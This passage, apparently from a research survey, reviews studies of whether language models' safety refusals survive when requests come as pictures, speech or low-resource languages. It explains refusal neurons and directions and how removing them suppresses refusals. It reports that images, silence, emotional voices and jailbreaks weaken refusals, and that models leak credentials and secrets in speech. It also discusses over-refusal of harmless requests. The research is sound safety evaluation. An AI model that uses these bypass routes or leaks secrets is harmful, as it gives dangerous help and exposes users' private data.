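Model age also matters, but some recent models still refuse less often when a request includes a picture. The two LLaVA models, from 2023 and early 2024, refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even as plain text. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026, refused nearly every written request on VISAFE-EVAL. However, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also recent, refused 26 and 22 points less often with pictures in the *MMALIGNER* test. Newer models seem to refuse blatant requests in either form but may still fail to refuse less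 explicit ones when part of the request is in a picture.

### The neurons behind refusals

Li and colleagues also searched inside the ten models for the neurons that produce refusals. They define a neuron as a single number that the network computes at a particular place, and each model has about a million candidates.

For text, they first compared neuron activity on harmful requests that the model refused with activity on harmless requests that it answered. They kept the roughly 2,000 neurons per model that differed most, and tested the strongest 500 by replacing each neuron's value with its average on harmless requests. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if this made the model clearly less likely to begin a refusal than the same change to 300 control neurons did. They then silenced the safety neurons and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the main ones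 stop working.

This produced 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. The team then repeated the search with harmful pictures, each paired with the same neutral question, and found at most nine visual safety neurons in any model. They found none in Gemma 4, although it refused most of the harmful pictures. They also found none in GLM-4.1V, but it refused so few pictures that there was little to detect.

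Silencing the text safety neurons lowered refusals of typed harmful requests by an average of 43 points. It also lowered refusals of harmful scenes with neutral text by 20 points, so the models partly rely on the same neurons to refuse pictures. Silencing the few visual neurons had almost no effect on typed requests. On harmful scenes, it raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others.

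Zhang, Li and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They used text alone to derive a refusal direction in each of four open-weight models. When they pushed the models' internal activations along that direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of harmless requests with pictures. With pushes of the same size in two other directions, the models refused 18% or less. The two teams disagree about how often refusal fails with pictures, but both find that the mechanism trained on text can still work when a picture is present.

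One collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used in the search for visual neurons, so the few neurons found may respond to features of that collection. The search could also have missed a visual safety mechanism spread over too many neurons for this method to detect. To look for such a mechanism, Li and colleagues removed whole directions from the models' activations. In the four models where they could measure both kinds of refusal, removing 50 directions instead of five reduced picture refusals by another 9 to 35 points, but text refusals by only another 1 to 5.

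They read this as a sign that text refusal is compact and visual refusal is spread out. The evidence that text refusal is compact is weak. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing even 100 text directions lowered refusals by only 7 points, compared with 3 for random directions. Silencing neurons sometimes changed the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse, and in the two Qwen3.5 models it mainly removed stock refusal phrases.

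### Measuring a model's refusal threshold

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes harm better or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two by also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Suppose that a model gives each request a risk score and refuses whenever the score is above a fixed threshold. The scores for harmless requests form a bell curve, and the scores for harmful requests form another of the same width but centred higher. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. The inverse normal function, z, converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Two measures follow:

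sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A higher value means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0, the model wrongly answers harmful requests as often as it wrongly refuses harmless ones. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

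Take an invented model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones as plain text:

d' = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

c = −[1.28 + (−1.28)] / 2 = 0

With a picture attached, it refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. Since z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.20) = −0.842:

d' = 1.645 − (−0.842) = 2.49

c = −[1.645 + (−0.842)] / 2 = −0.40

The model has become stricter. It now refuses 95% of harmful requests, up from 90%, but it also refuses twice as many harmless ones, and it is slightly worse at telling the two apart. A tester who sent only harmful requests would see the higher refusal rate and report an improvement.

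### What an empty picture does

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, used these measures to test the effect of a picture with no content. They sent 17 open-weight models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image. They ran five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings in total.

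The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The table reverses the sign of the change in c, as the team does, so a positive shift means a stricter model.

| Refusal rate | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% | +0.73 |
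| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 40.9% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% | +0.03 (unclear) |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% | −0.85 |

With a picture attached, almost the only change in LLaVA was its threshold for refusing. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half, but its sensitivity stayed at about 1.1 because its refusals of harmless requests fell too. Pixtral refused far fewer harmful requests but about as many harmless ones as before, so its sensitivity fell from 1.76 to about 1.0. Across all 22 settings, sensitivity showed no clear change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

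The team cannot explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL 8B moved in opposite directions. So did two versions of LLaVA-1.5, and InternVL3.5 with reasoning on and off. A developer therefore cannot infer the direction from the model family and would have to test each version.

Several controls suggest that the presence of an image matters more than its content. A single everyday photograph shifted the thresholds about as much as the blank image did, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the direction of the shift in the 15 clearly affected settings where the team tested this. Neutral filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of those 15 settings. In the other four, the text moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further,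 so the extra length could be the cause in those settings.

The shift also occurs when the image comes after the request. A language model processes its input from left to right, so a later image cannot change how the model encodes the request, but it can still affect the decision that follows. To test this in Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the average change that a blank image makes to the model's internal state at the end of the input. When they added that change to the model's state for 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. Removing it for the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

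Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their results disprove the claim by Li and colleagues that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image", but the two teams' measurements are closer than that suggests. For Qwen3-VL 8B, both teams found that adding a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests only slightly, from roughly 97% to 98.5%. Refusals of risky-sounding but harmless requests rose much more, from 50% to 78%, but most of VISAFE-EVAL's harmless questions are far from borderline. The text can still matter most when a request is obviously harmful or obviously innocent, while the image determines whether the model refuses in many cases in between.

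Zhang, Feng and colleagues counted refusals but did not grade the harm in the answers. Their counts therefore don't show whether the models that refused less also gave more harmful answers, which is the important question for safety. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) graded harm in the control tests for their study of attack images, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models, with and without an unrelated harmless photograph.

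| Attack success rate | Text only | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% |

The photograph did not make harmful answers much more common in any of the five models. But these models did not include any of the seven settings where the blank image had weakened refusals, so the tests do not rule out a larger effect in those settings.

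### Few results on closed frontier models

Only a few studies from 2026 compare text and picture versions of the same harmful requests on closed models, and none of those discussed here covers the strongest models now on sale. The clearest sign of a gap is in *MMALIGNER*, where refusals by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash fell, but the paper does not report how many of the resulting answers were harmful.

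Other comparisons found smaller or mixed effects. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave few unsafe answers overall. Adding the image slightly increased the number for both, but the increase was statistically significant only for Gemini. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harm across eight model releases. Its estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were more harmful when the request included a picture, while GPT-5's were less harmful.

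The type of request may explain some of this variation. The near-zero rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from complete typed requests beside an irrelevant photograph, which is the easiest of the four cases for refusal training done mostly in text. The falls of 22 and 26 points come from requests whose harmful part was in the picture.

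## Speech experiments: the same harmful request spoken aloud

Speech allows a closer comparison with text than translations or pictures do, because a user can speak a harmful request word for word. In tests from 2026, the stronger models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. They did much worse when the words were harmless and the risk was in the speaker's voice or the background.

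### Transcription pipelines and direct speech models

Many voice products are pipelines that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. A pipeline keeps whatever refusals the model learned from text, just as it "trivially preserves" the model's ability to handle new instructions (*DirectSpeech2LLM*, 2026).

A speech language model takes in sound directly, so it could refuse a typed request but answer the same request spoken aloud. Only this design can make refusals differ between text and speech when the words are identical.

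Pipelines have a different weakness. As Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, point out, transcription discards accent, emotion and speaking style. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the loss as an "acoustic surplus":

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the right response. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures, in bits, how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the right response. For an openly harmful request, the words alone show that the model should refuse, so the surplus is close to zero.

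Suppose adults and children ask the same question about a power drill equally often, and the right response depends only on who is asking. The transcript is identical either way, so it provides 0 bits of information about which response is right. A recording in which the speaker's age is obvious provides 1 bit, which a pipeline that passes on only the words cannot recover.

A speech language model can still behave much like a pipeline. Billa compared several speech models with pipelines built on the same language models. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox nearly always agreed with its matching pipeline, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found that speech language models represent the words of the transcript internally and rely on them. This internal transcript could help refusals learned from text carry over to speech.

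A model with access to the speaker's voice may not use it. In Billa's emotion recognition test, three open-weight speech language models scored 30% to 44%, while the best pipeline scored 52% using only the words. Billa did not test refusals, but *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) looks for the refusal mechanism in such models.

### Plain requests in text and speech

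OpenAI compared refusals in text and audio when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison in English and Chinese. It tested six models, two of them with and without extended reasoning, making eight variants. When the words themselves were harmful, it presented each request as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as "diverse" speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds.

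| Plainly harmful requests refused | English text | English speech (clean) | Chinese text | Chinese speech (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0% | not tested | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 93.5% |

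In these figures, an answer counts as a refusal if it redirects the user to safe help without giving harmful details. No variant's refusal rate fell by more than 1.6 points in either language between text and clean speech, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by almost 10 points in English. Diverse voices changed the rates by less than 1 point in English and by up to 3.4 points in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues discarded every clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the remaining recordings were easier to understand than much real speech. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, so the results apply less well to speakers whose speech current systems already recognise poorly.

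Jailbreaks weakened refusals in both text and speech, but usually no more in speech than in text. Gemini 3 Flash refused only 17.4% of single-message jailbreaks in English text, compared with 47.7% when they were spoken. Kimi-Audio refused more in text (78.0%) than in speech (63.3%). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to give longer, more detailed harmful answers to text and short refusals to speech. Another possible reason is that people developed many jailbreaks in writing, and some may lose their effect when read aloud, as jailbreak wording did when researchers translated it into Korean.

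### Older models and emotional voices

Refusals carried over less reliably in some older models. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a speech synthesiser read 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotional ones, each at three levels of intensity. They played the 8,320 clips to ten older models, two of them closed (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

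| Share of requests | Not refused, text | Not refused, speech | Harmful answer, text | Harmful answer, speech | Harmful answer, range across emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% | 87.0% | 23.7% | 28.1% | 21.7–34.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4% | 75.2% | 48.5% | 73.6% | 70.8–81.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 10.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 3.1–8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
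| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.8–4.8% |

Speech raised the unsafe rate in six of the ten models and lowered it in four. Here too, the size of the change depends on the measure. For SALMONN 7B, the share of requests it did not refuse rose by 67 percentage points, but the share that received harmful answers rose by less than 5.

The most dangerous emotion varied by model. Anger had a clear effect on MiniCPM-o, which gave harmful answers to 3.3% of neutral requests, 8.0% of angry ones and 16.9% of very angry ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best and worst emotions differed by only 2 points. Medium intensity was the riskiest for only five of the ten models, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it is often the riskiest. They also examined intensity only in the emotion with the highest unsafe rate for each model, which makes chance differences more likely to look meaningful.

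Aloufi and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2-Audio from 2024 and Phi-4-Multimodal from 2025, on 1,400 harmful requests read in one synthetic voice. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to about 11% of the spoken requests it understood, and Phi-4 to about 10%. Safety was 31% worse in speech than in text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4, by their measure of relative decline. They argue that a model's design determines how safely it handles speech, but both models take audio directly, so the experiment could not show whether a pipeline that transcribes speech first would have done better.

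Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio had a slightly lower unsafe rate in speech (1.8%) than in text (2.3%). They used different requests from Aloufi and colleagues, who also counted risky answers with warnings as harmful.

The choice of requests can matter more than any of these design choices. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, paired spoken requests with short first-person videos like those smart glasses record. The requests referred to everyday situations and to people who might come to harm. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse 77% of them, although Qwen2.5-Omni had given almost no harmful answers in the emotion study. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a much newer model, failed to refuse 46.2%.

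Those rates are not comparable with the others in this section. Han and colleagues counted every answer as unsafe unless it refused or withheld harmful help, so misunderstandings may have raised the totals. The video may also have affected the answers. Even so, a near-perfect score on blunt requests is weak evidence that a voice assistant will refuse less obvious ones.

### Human voices in five languages

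Most speech tests use synthetic English voices. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues instead asked 52 researchers to record harmful material in their own voices for RedVox, a test set in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish (*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, 2026). Only half agreed to have their recordings released. In a later questionnaire, most participants said that speaking harmful words made them feel more responsible than writing them did.

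About two-thirds of the items in the released test set concern crime, weapons, drugs, self-harm or sexual content, and the rest concern stereotypes. Eight models answered the items. GPT-5.5 labeled an answer "controversial" if it was neither fully benign nor clearly harmful, and "safe by accident" if it was harmless only because the model had misunderstood.

| Share of answers | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in worst other language |
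|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 5% | 19% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 12% | 26% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 14% | 28% |

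The three proprietary models had unsafe rates of 3.1% or less. Voxtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, reached 28% in both Spanish and French. On average, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, which all have plenty of training text and speech. True rates may be somewhat higher, because in a sample that people also checked, GPT-5.5 labeled as unsafe only 57% of the answers that the human reviewers considered unsafe. Most of its errors involved the controversial category.

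GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate but by far the highest rate of accidentally safe answers. It misunderstood requests more often in German, and it misunderstood non-native speakers of English more often than native ones. Without the accidentally safe answers, 4.8% of its answers were unsafe or controversial (4.3 of the remaining 90.1 points). That is still the lowest rate of the eight models, so misunderstanding does not account for its good result. But nobody knows how it would have answered the requests it misheard, and it would understand more of them if its speech recognition improved.

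### A silent recording

Savoldi and colleagues also tested whether audio affects the models' responses when it contains none of the request. They sent the models a harmful request as text alone, and then the same text with six seconds of silence, ambient noise or indistinct voices. In a separate condition, the user spoke the harmful part and typed a short follow-up question.

They estimated the effect on the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer, allowing for differences between models, languages, requests and speakers. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Compared with the spoken condition, the odds were 0.66 times as high with silence and 0.38 times as high with text alone. It follows that:

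adding silence to text multiplies the odds by 0.66 ÷ 0.38 = 1.74

speaking the harmful part multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.38 = 2.63

For example, a request with a 10% chance of a bad answer in text has odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. Silence raises the odds to 0.193, a chance of about 16%, and speech raises them to 0.292, or about 23%.

These averages combine models with very different results. Voxtral and Phi-4 became much less safe when audio was present, and some audio conditions raised Voxtral's combined rate of unsafe and controversial answers by up to 20 points over text. Qwen3-Omni did worse with only one type of audio. The increase for the Gemini models was not significantly larger than for GPT-realtime-2, the reference model.

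The result with silence is the cleaner evidence because the written request did not change. It resembles the effect of a blank picture, which shifts some vision-language models' threshold for refusing. But Savoldi and colleagues sent no harmless requests for comparison, so it is unclear whether silence made the models less strict in general or worse at recognising harm. The researchers also never tested a fully spoken request. Their spoken condition split each request between speech and text, which may have made the harm harder to recognise.

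### Passwords and account numbers

The gap between text and speech is much larger for requests involving credentials than for plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave the models invented card numbers, passwords, access keys and similar secrets, then asked them to repeat, format, check or save the values. They counted a leak whenever any part of the secret appeared in the answer. They ran a similar test with confidential personal matters, such as health or relationships, and some of those requests asked the model to help spread the information.

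| Leakage, English and Chinese combined | Credentials, text | Credentials, speech | Personal matters, text | Personal matters, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 14.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 37.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of these models that usually protected credentials in text, and it lost most of that protection in speech. The open-weight models leaked most of the credentials in both, though slightly fewer in speech. The finding therefore applies to Google's two models, not to speech in general.

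When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the credential requests in clean English speech as involving sensitive information, yet it leaked the secret in 88.8% of the matching tasks, so failure to recognise the secrets does not explain the increase. Part of the increase might come from a reasonable conversational habit, since people often repeat a number to confirm that they heard it correctly, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The leakage rate also overstates the immediate harm, because repeating a password to the person who has just said it is less serious than disclosing it to someone else.

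Leaks on requests about personal matters are harder to excuse, and the gaps between languages and between text and speech seem to add up for these requests. Gemini 3 Pro's leak rate rose from 2.5% in text to 22.3% in diverse speech in English, and from 13.5% to 68.0% in Chinese. A developer who tested Chinese only in text and speech only in English would have missed the worst result.

### When only the sound reveals the risk

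In the second part of their study, Wang and colleagues used requests that are harmless as text. A child asks how to use a power drill, for example, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. In other tests, a child can be heard while an adult asks about graphic films, or bystanders can overhear a question about a sensitive diagnosis. A language model and a human reviewer first confirmed that each transcript was acceptable on its own.

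Depending on the cue, the right response was to refuse, redirect the speaker to an adult, or warn that other people were listening. The model earned credit only if it mentioned the cue. Before every test, the team reminded the model that age, emotion, delivery and background sounds might matter, so results could be worse in ordinary use, without that reminder.

| Responses that took account of the cue | Child's voice | Slurred speech | Child in background | Bystanders |
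|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning on | 18.5% | 25.9% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 40.3% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5% | 76.1% | 42.5% | 94.3% |
| Text models, cue written out | 92.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o-Audio answered every child as it would an adult. The last row is from a check on the test itself, in which the team gave text models the same words with an added note such as "The speaker is a child". These models nearly always responded appropriately. For the first three cues, the row shows the safest result from three models, so it is a demanding standard.

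The team tested whether the speech models had missed the cues by replacing each request with a direct question about the sound, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Qwen3-Omni identified 90.0% of the children's voices but took account of them in only 0.5% of its answers. GPT-4o-Audio identified 92.8% of the slurred voices and acted on 2.7%. For these models, at least, failure to hear the cues explains little of the failure to act on them.

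The clips in this check seem to contain only children's voices, so a model that tends to answer "child" would score well without recognising age at all. A separate question with three possible ages is less open to that bias. On that question, Qwen3-Omni scored 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 76%, compared with 33% for random guessing and 95% for people. The models can detect age from speech, but less well than the first question suggests.

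Wang and colleagues then gave the speech models the cue in writing too, which divides each shortfall into two parts:

total shortfall = (score with written cue − score with sound) + (text reference − score with written cue)

The first part disappears when the model receives the cue in words. The second remains, which suggests that the model does not know what to do even when the cue is explicit. For Gemini 3 Pro and children's voices:

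92.5 − 39.5 = (85.0 − 39.5) + (92.5 − 85.0) = 45.5 + 7.5 = 53.0 points

For angry speakers who asked about dangerous tools:

88.8 − 16.3 = (32.0 − 16.3) + (88.8 − 32.0) = 15.7 + 56.8 = 72.5 points

Gemini 3 Pro usually responded appropriately when text identified the speaker as a child, but not when the voice was the only cue. With angry speakers, it usually failed even when the text said the speaker was angry. Weaker models such as Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio often could not tell that the speaker was a child, so developers would have to improve how well these models recognise speakers as well as how they respond.

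Most of these voices were synthetic. When three adults recorded the scripts for some of the tests, average results changed by at most 3.2 points. The recordings did not include children's voices or slurred speech, but human listeners correctly identified about 98% of the synthetic versions of these. *ParaBridge* (2026) presents cases in which a model trained to use vocal cues recognised a child and suggested adult supervision, so developers can teach this behaviour.

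### Old failures and new ones

Some of these failures occurred because speech weakened protections that the models already had in text. Gemini 3 Pro usually protected credentials in text and usually leaked them in speech. Voxtral and Phi-4 gave more harmful answers to the same written request when a recording accompanied it. Developers could have found these problems by repeating an existing text test with audio and comparing the results. The open-weight models' credential leaks are different, because those models had never learned to prevent them in text.

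A child's voice is a less clear case. A child who types the question about the drill will probably also get the adult answer, so speech does not make that child less safe. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which introduces a test set of the same requests in children's and adults' voices, makes a similar point. Text models have the same problem with children. Speech models could reduce it because the voice gives them evidence of the speaker's age, but most do not use that evidence.

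Using that evidence could also lead an assistant to refuse harmless requests because of how someone sounds, for example if it treats an adult with a high-pitched voice as a child or asks a person with a speech disability whether they are drunk. Background sound can also make a harmful-sounding request innocent. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models on such requests to measure over-refusal.

Speech also creates risks that typed text does not. Everyone in the room can hear a spoken answer about a medical diagnosis. Overlapping speech can also lead a model to give harmful answers that it withholds when it hears the same request alone. In another test, one person told the assistant a secret and a different person later asked for it. Gemini 3 Pro did best but still revealed about 36% of the secrets to impostors in English.

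A recording can also reveal, or seem to reveal, private facts about the speaker. Wang and colleagues asked models to guess people's income, health, education, social class and weight from real voice clips. Most models refused fewer than 5% of these questions, though their guesses were often little better than chance. GPT-4o-Audio refused 98% of the questions about income and 92% of those about weight, but only 11% of those about health. A model can therefore learn to refuse a kind of request that doesn't arise in text, but it may still answer questions about some private facts that are just as sensitive as the ones it refuses to guess.

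## Inside the models: where refusal is lost between input and answer

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it refuses in English, the answer alone does not show what went wrong. Researchers can look for the cause in open-weight models by reading the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them, and checking whether the model now refuses.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

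The simplest explanation for a missing refusal is that the model does not understand the request. If so, its internal state should contain little information about the request's meaning, and it should also answer harmless requests in the same language poorly.

The model may instead interpret the request correctly but not represent it as harmful. It would then handle harmless requests well, but harmful and harmless requests would look alike in the part of its internal state that determines whether it refuses.

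Or the model's internal signal of harm may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Harmful and harmless requests would then still differ clearly inside the model, but less than in English, and strengthening the signal should restore refusals.

Boosting the signal by the same amount for every request helps test this last explanation. If harmful requests are already close to being refused, most of the added refusals should be of harmful requests. If the model doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, refusals of both should rise about equally.

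### How to estimate a direction and read a probe

A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. Researchers usually record the vector at the end of the request, just before the model begins to answer. They do this for a hundred or more harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

direction = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

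Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic. If the harmful requests average (6, 5) and the harmless ones (3, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a request, researchers multiply its vector by v, number by number, and add the results:

harmful average: 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6

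harmless average: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

new request at (4, 3): 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8

A probe uses such scores to classify requests as harmful or harmless. Researchers often report how well it separates the two as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

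The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score 7 to 9 and harmless ones 1 to 3. In another language, harmful requests score 3.5 to 4.5 and harmless ones 1 to 2. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in the other language.

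A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test for use, researchers change the vector h while the model is running:

removing the direction: h − (score × v)

adding the direction: h + λv

The number λ sets how much of v to add. In the example, λ = 2.8 raises the new request's score from 4.8 to 7.6, the average for harmful requests. Researchers typically test each layer and keep the one where removing the direction reduces refusals most.

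Some studies call the result a harmfulness direction and others call it a refusal direction. This method cannot separate harmfulness from refusal when a model refuses most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

### Weak separation or a weak signal?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, argued for a version of the second explanation. They compared 14 languages and found nearly parallel refusal directions. Removing the English direction made models answer many more harmful requests in the other languages, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect. But harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English, which the team saw as a key reason why harmful requests get through.

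Their figures fit this only partly. They measured the clusters with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each cluster is compact and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. The clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German, yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Aziz and colleagues tested the weak-signal explanation on an extended version of the same data. They estimated a single direction from ten high-resource languages together and used it to score requests in 13 others, six of them low-resource. Refusals fell even though the AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in the weakest cases.

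| Harmful requests refused | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Layer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 20 |

In all three models, harmful requests had lower average scores in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range where the model usually refuses. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones, as expected if the signal is weak there.

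It does not account for every failure. The team also built a version that added the direction only when a small classifier judged the request harmful. This version raised average refusals in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% of the remaining failures occurred even though the classifier had flagged the request. Qwen's refusals in Amharic rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, but for 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests, the system added the direction and Qwen still did not refuse.

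Poor understanding of the languages may also contribute. The team ran a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six low-resource languages to check that the boost did no damage. Even without the boost, the three models scored only 23% to 34.5%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The test may understate what the models know, since Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones. However, a model can recognize signs of danger in a sentence without fully understanding it.

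The choice of requests may also inflate the probe's score. The harmful requests came from safety-test collections and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the groups differ in topic and style as well as in harm. A probe could score well partly by recognising mentions of weapons or hacking.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages: Belarusian, Tajik, and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia.

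| Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

Here refusals do fall roughly as separation falls. Adding the English direction cut failures by about half in Tajik and Bashkir and nearly eliminated them in Belarusian.

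Directions estimated from Tajik or Bashkir requests did not work even in those languages. Removing the Bashkir direction should have made the model refuse less in Bashkir, but it refused more, and the share of harmful requests it did not refuse fell from 88% to 72%. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, so part of the signal may appear in later layers.

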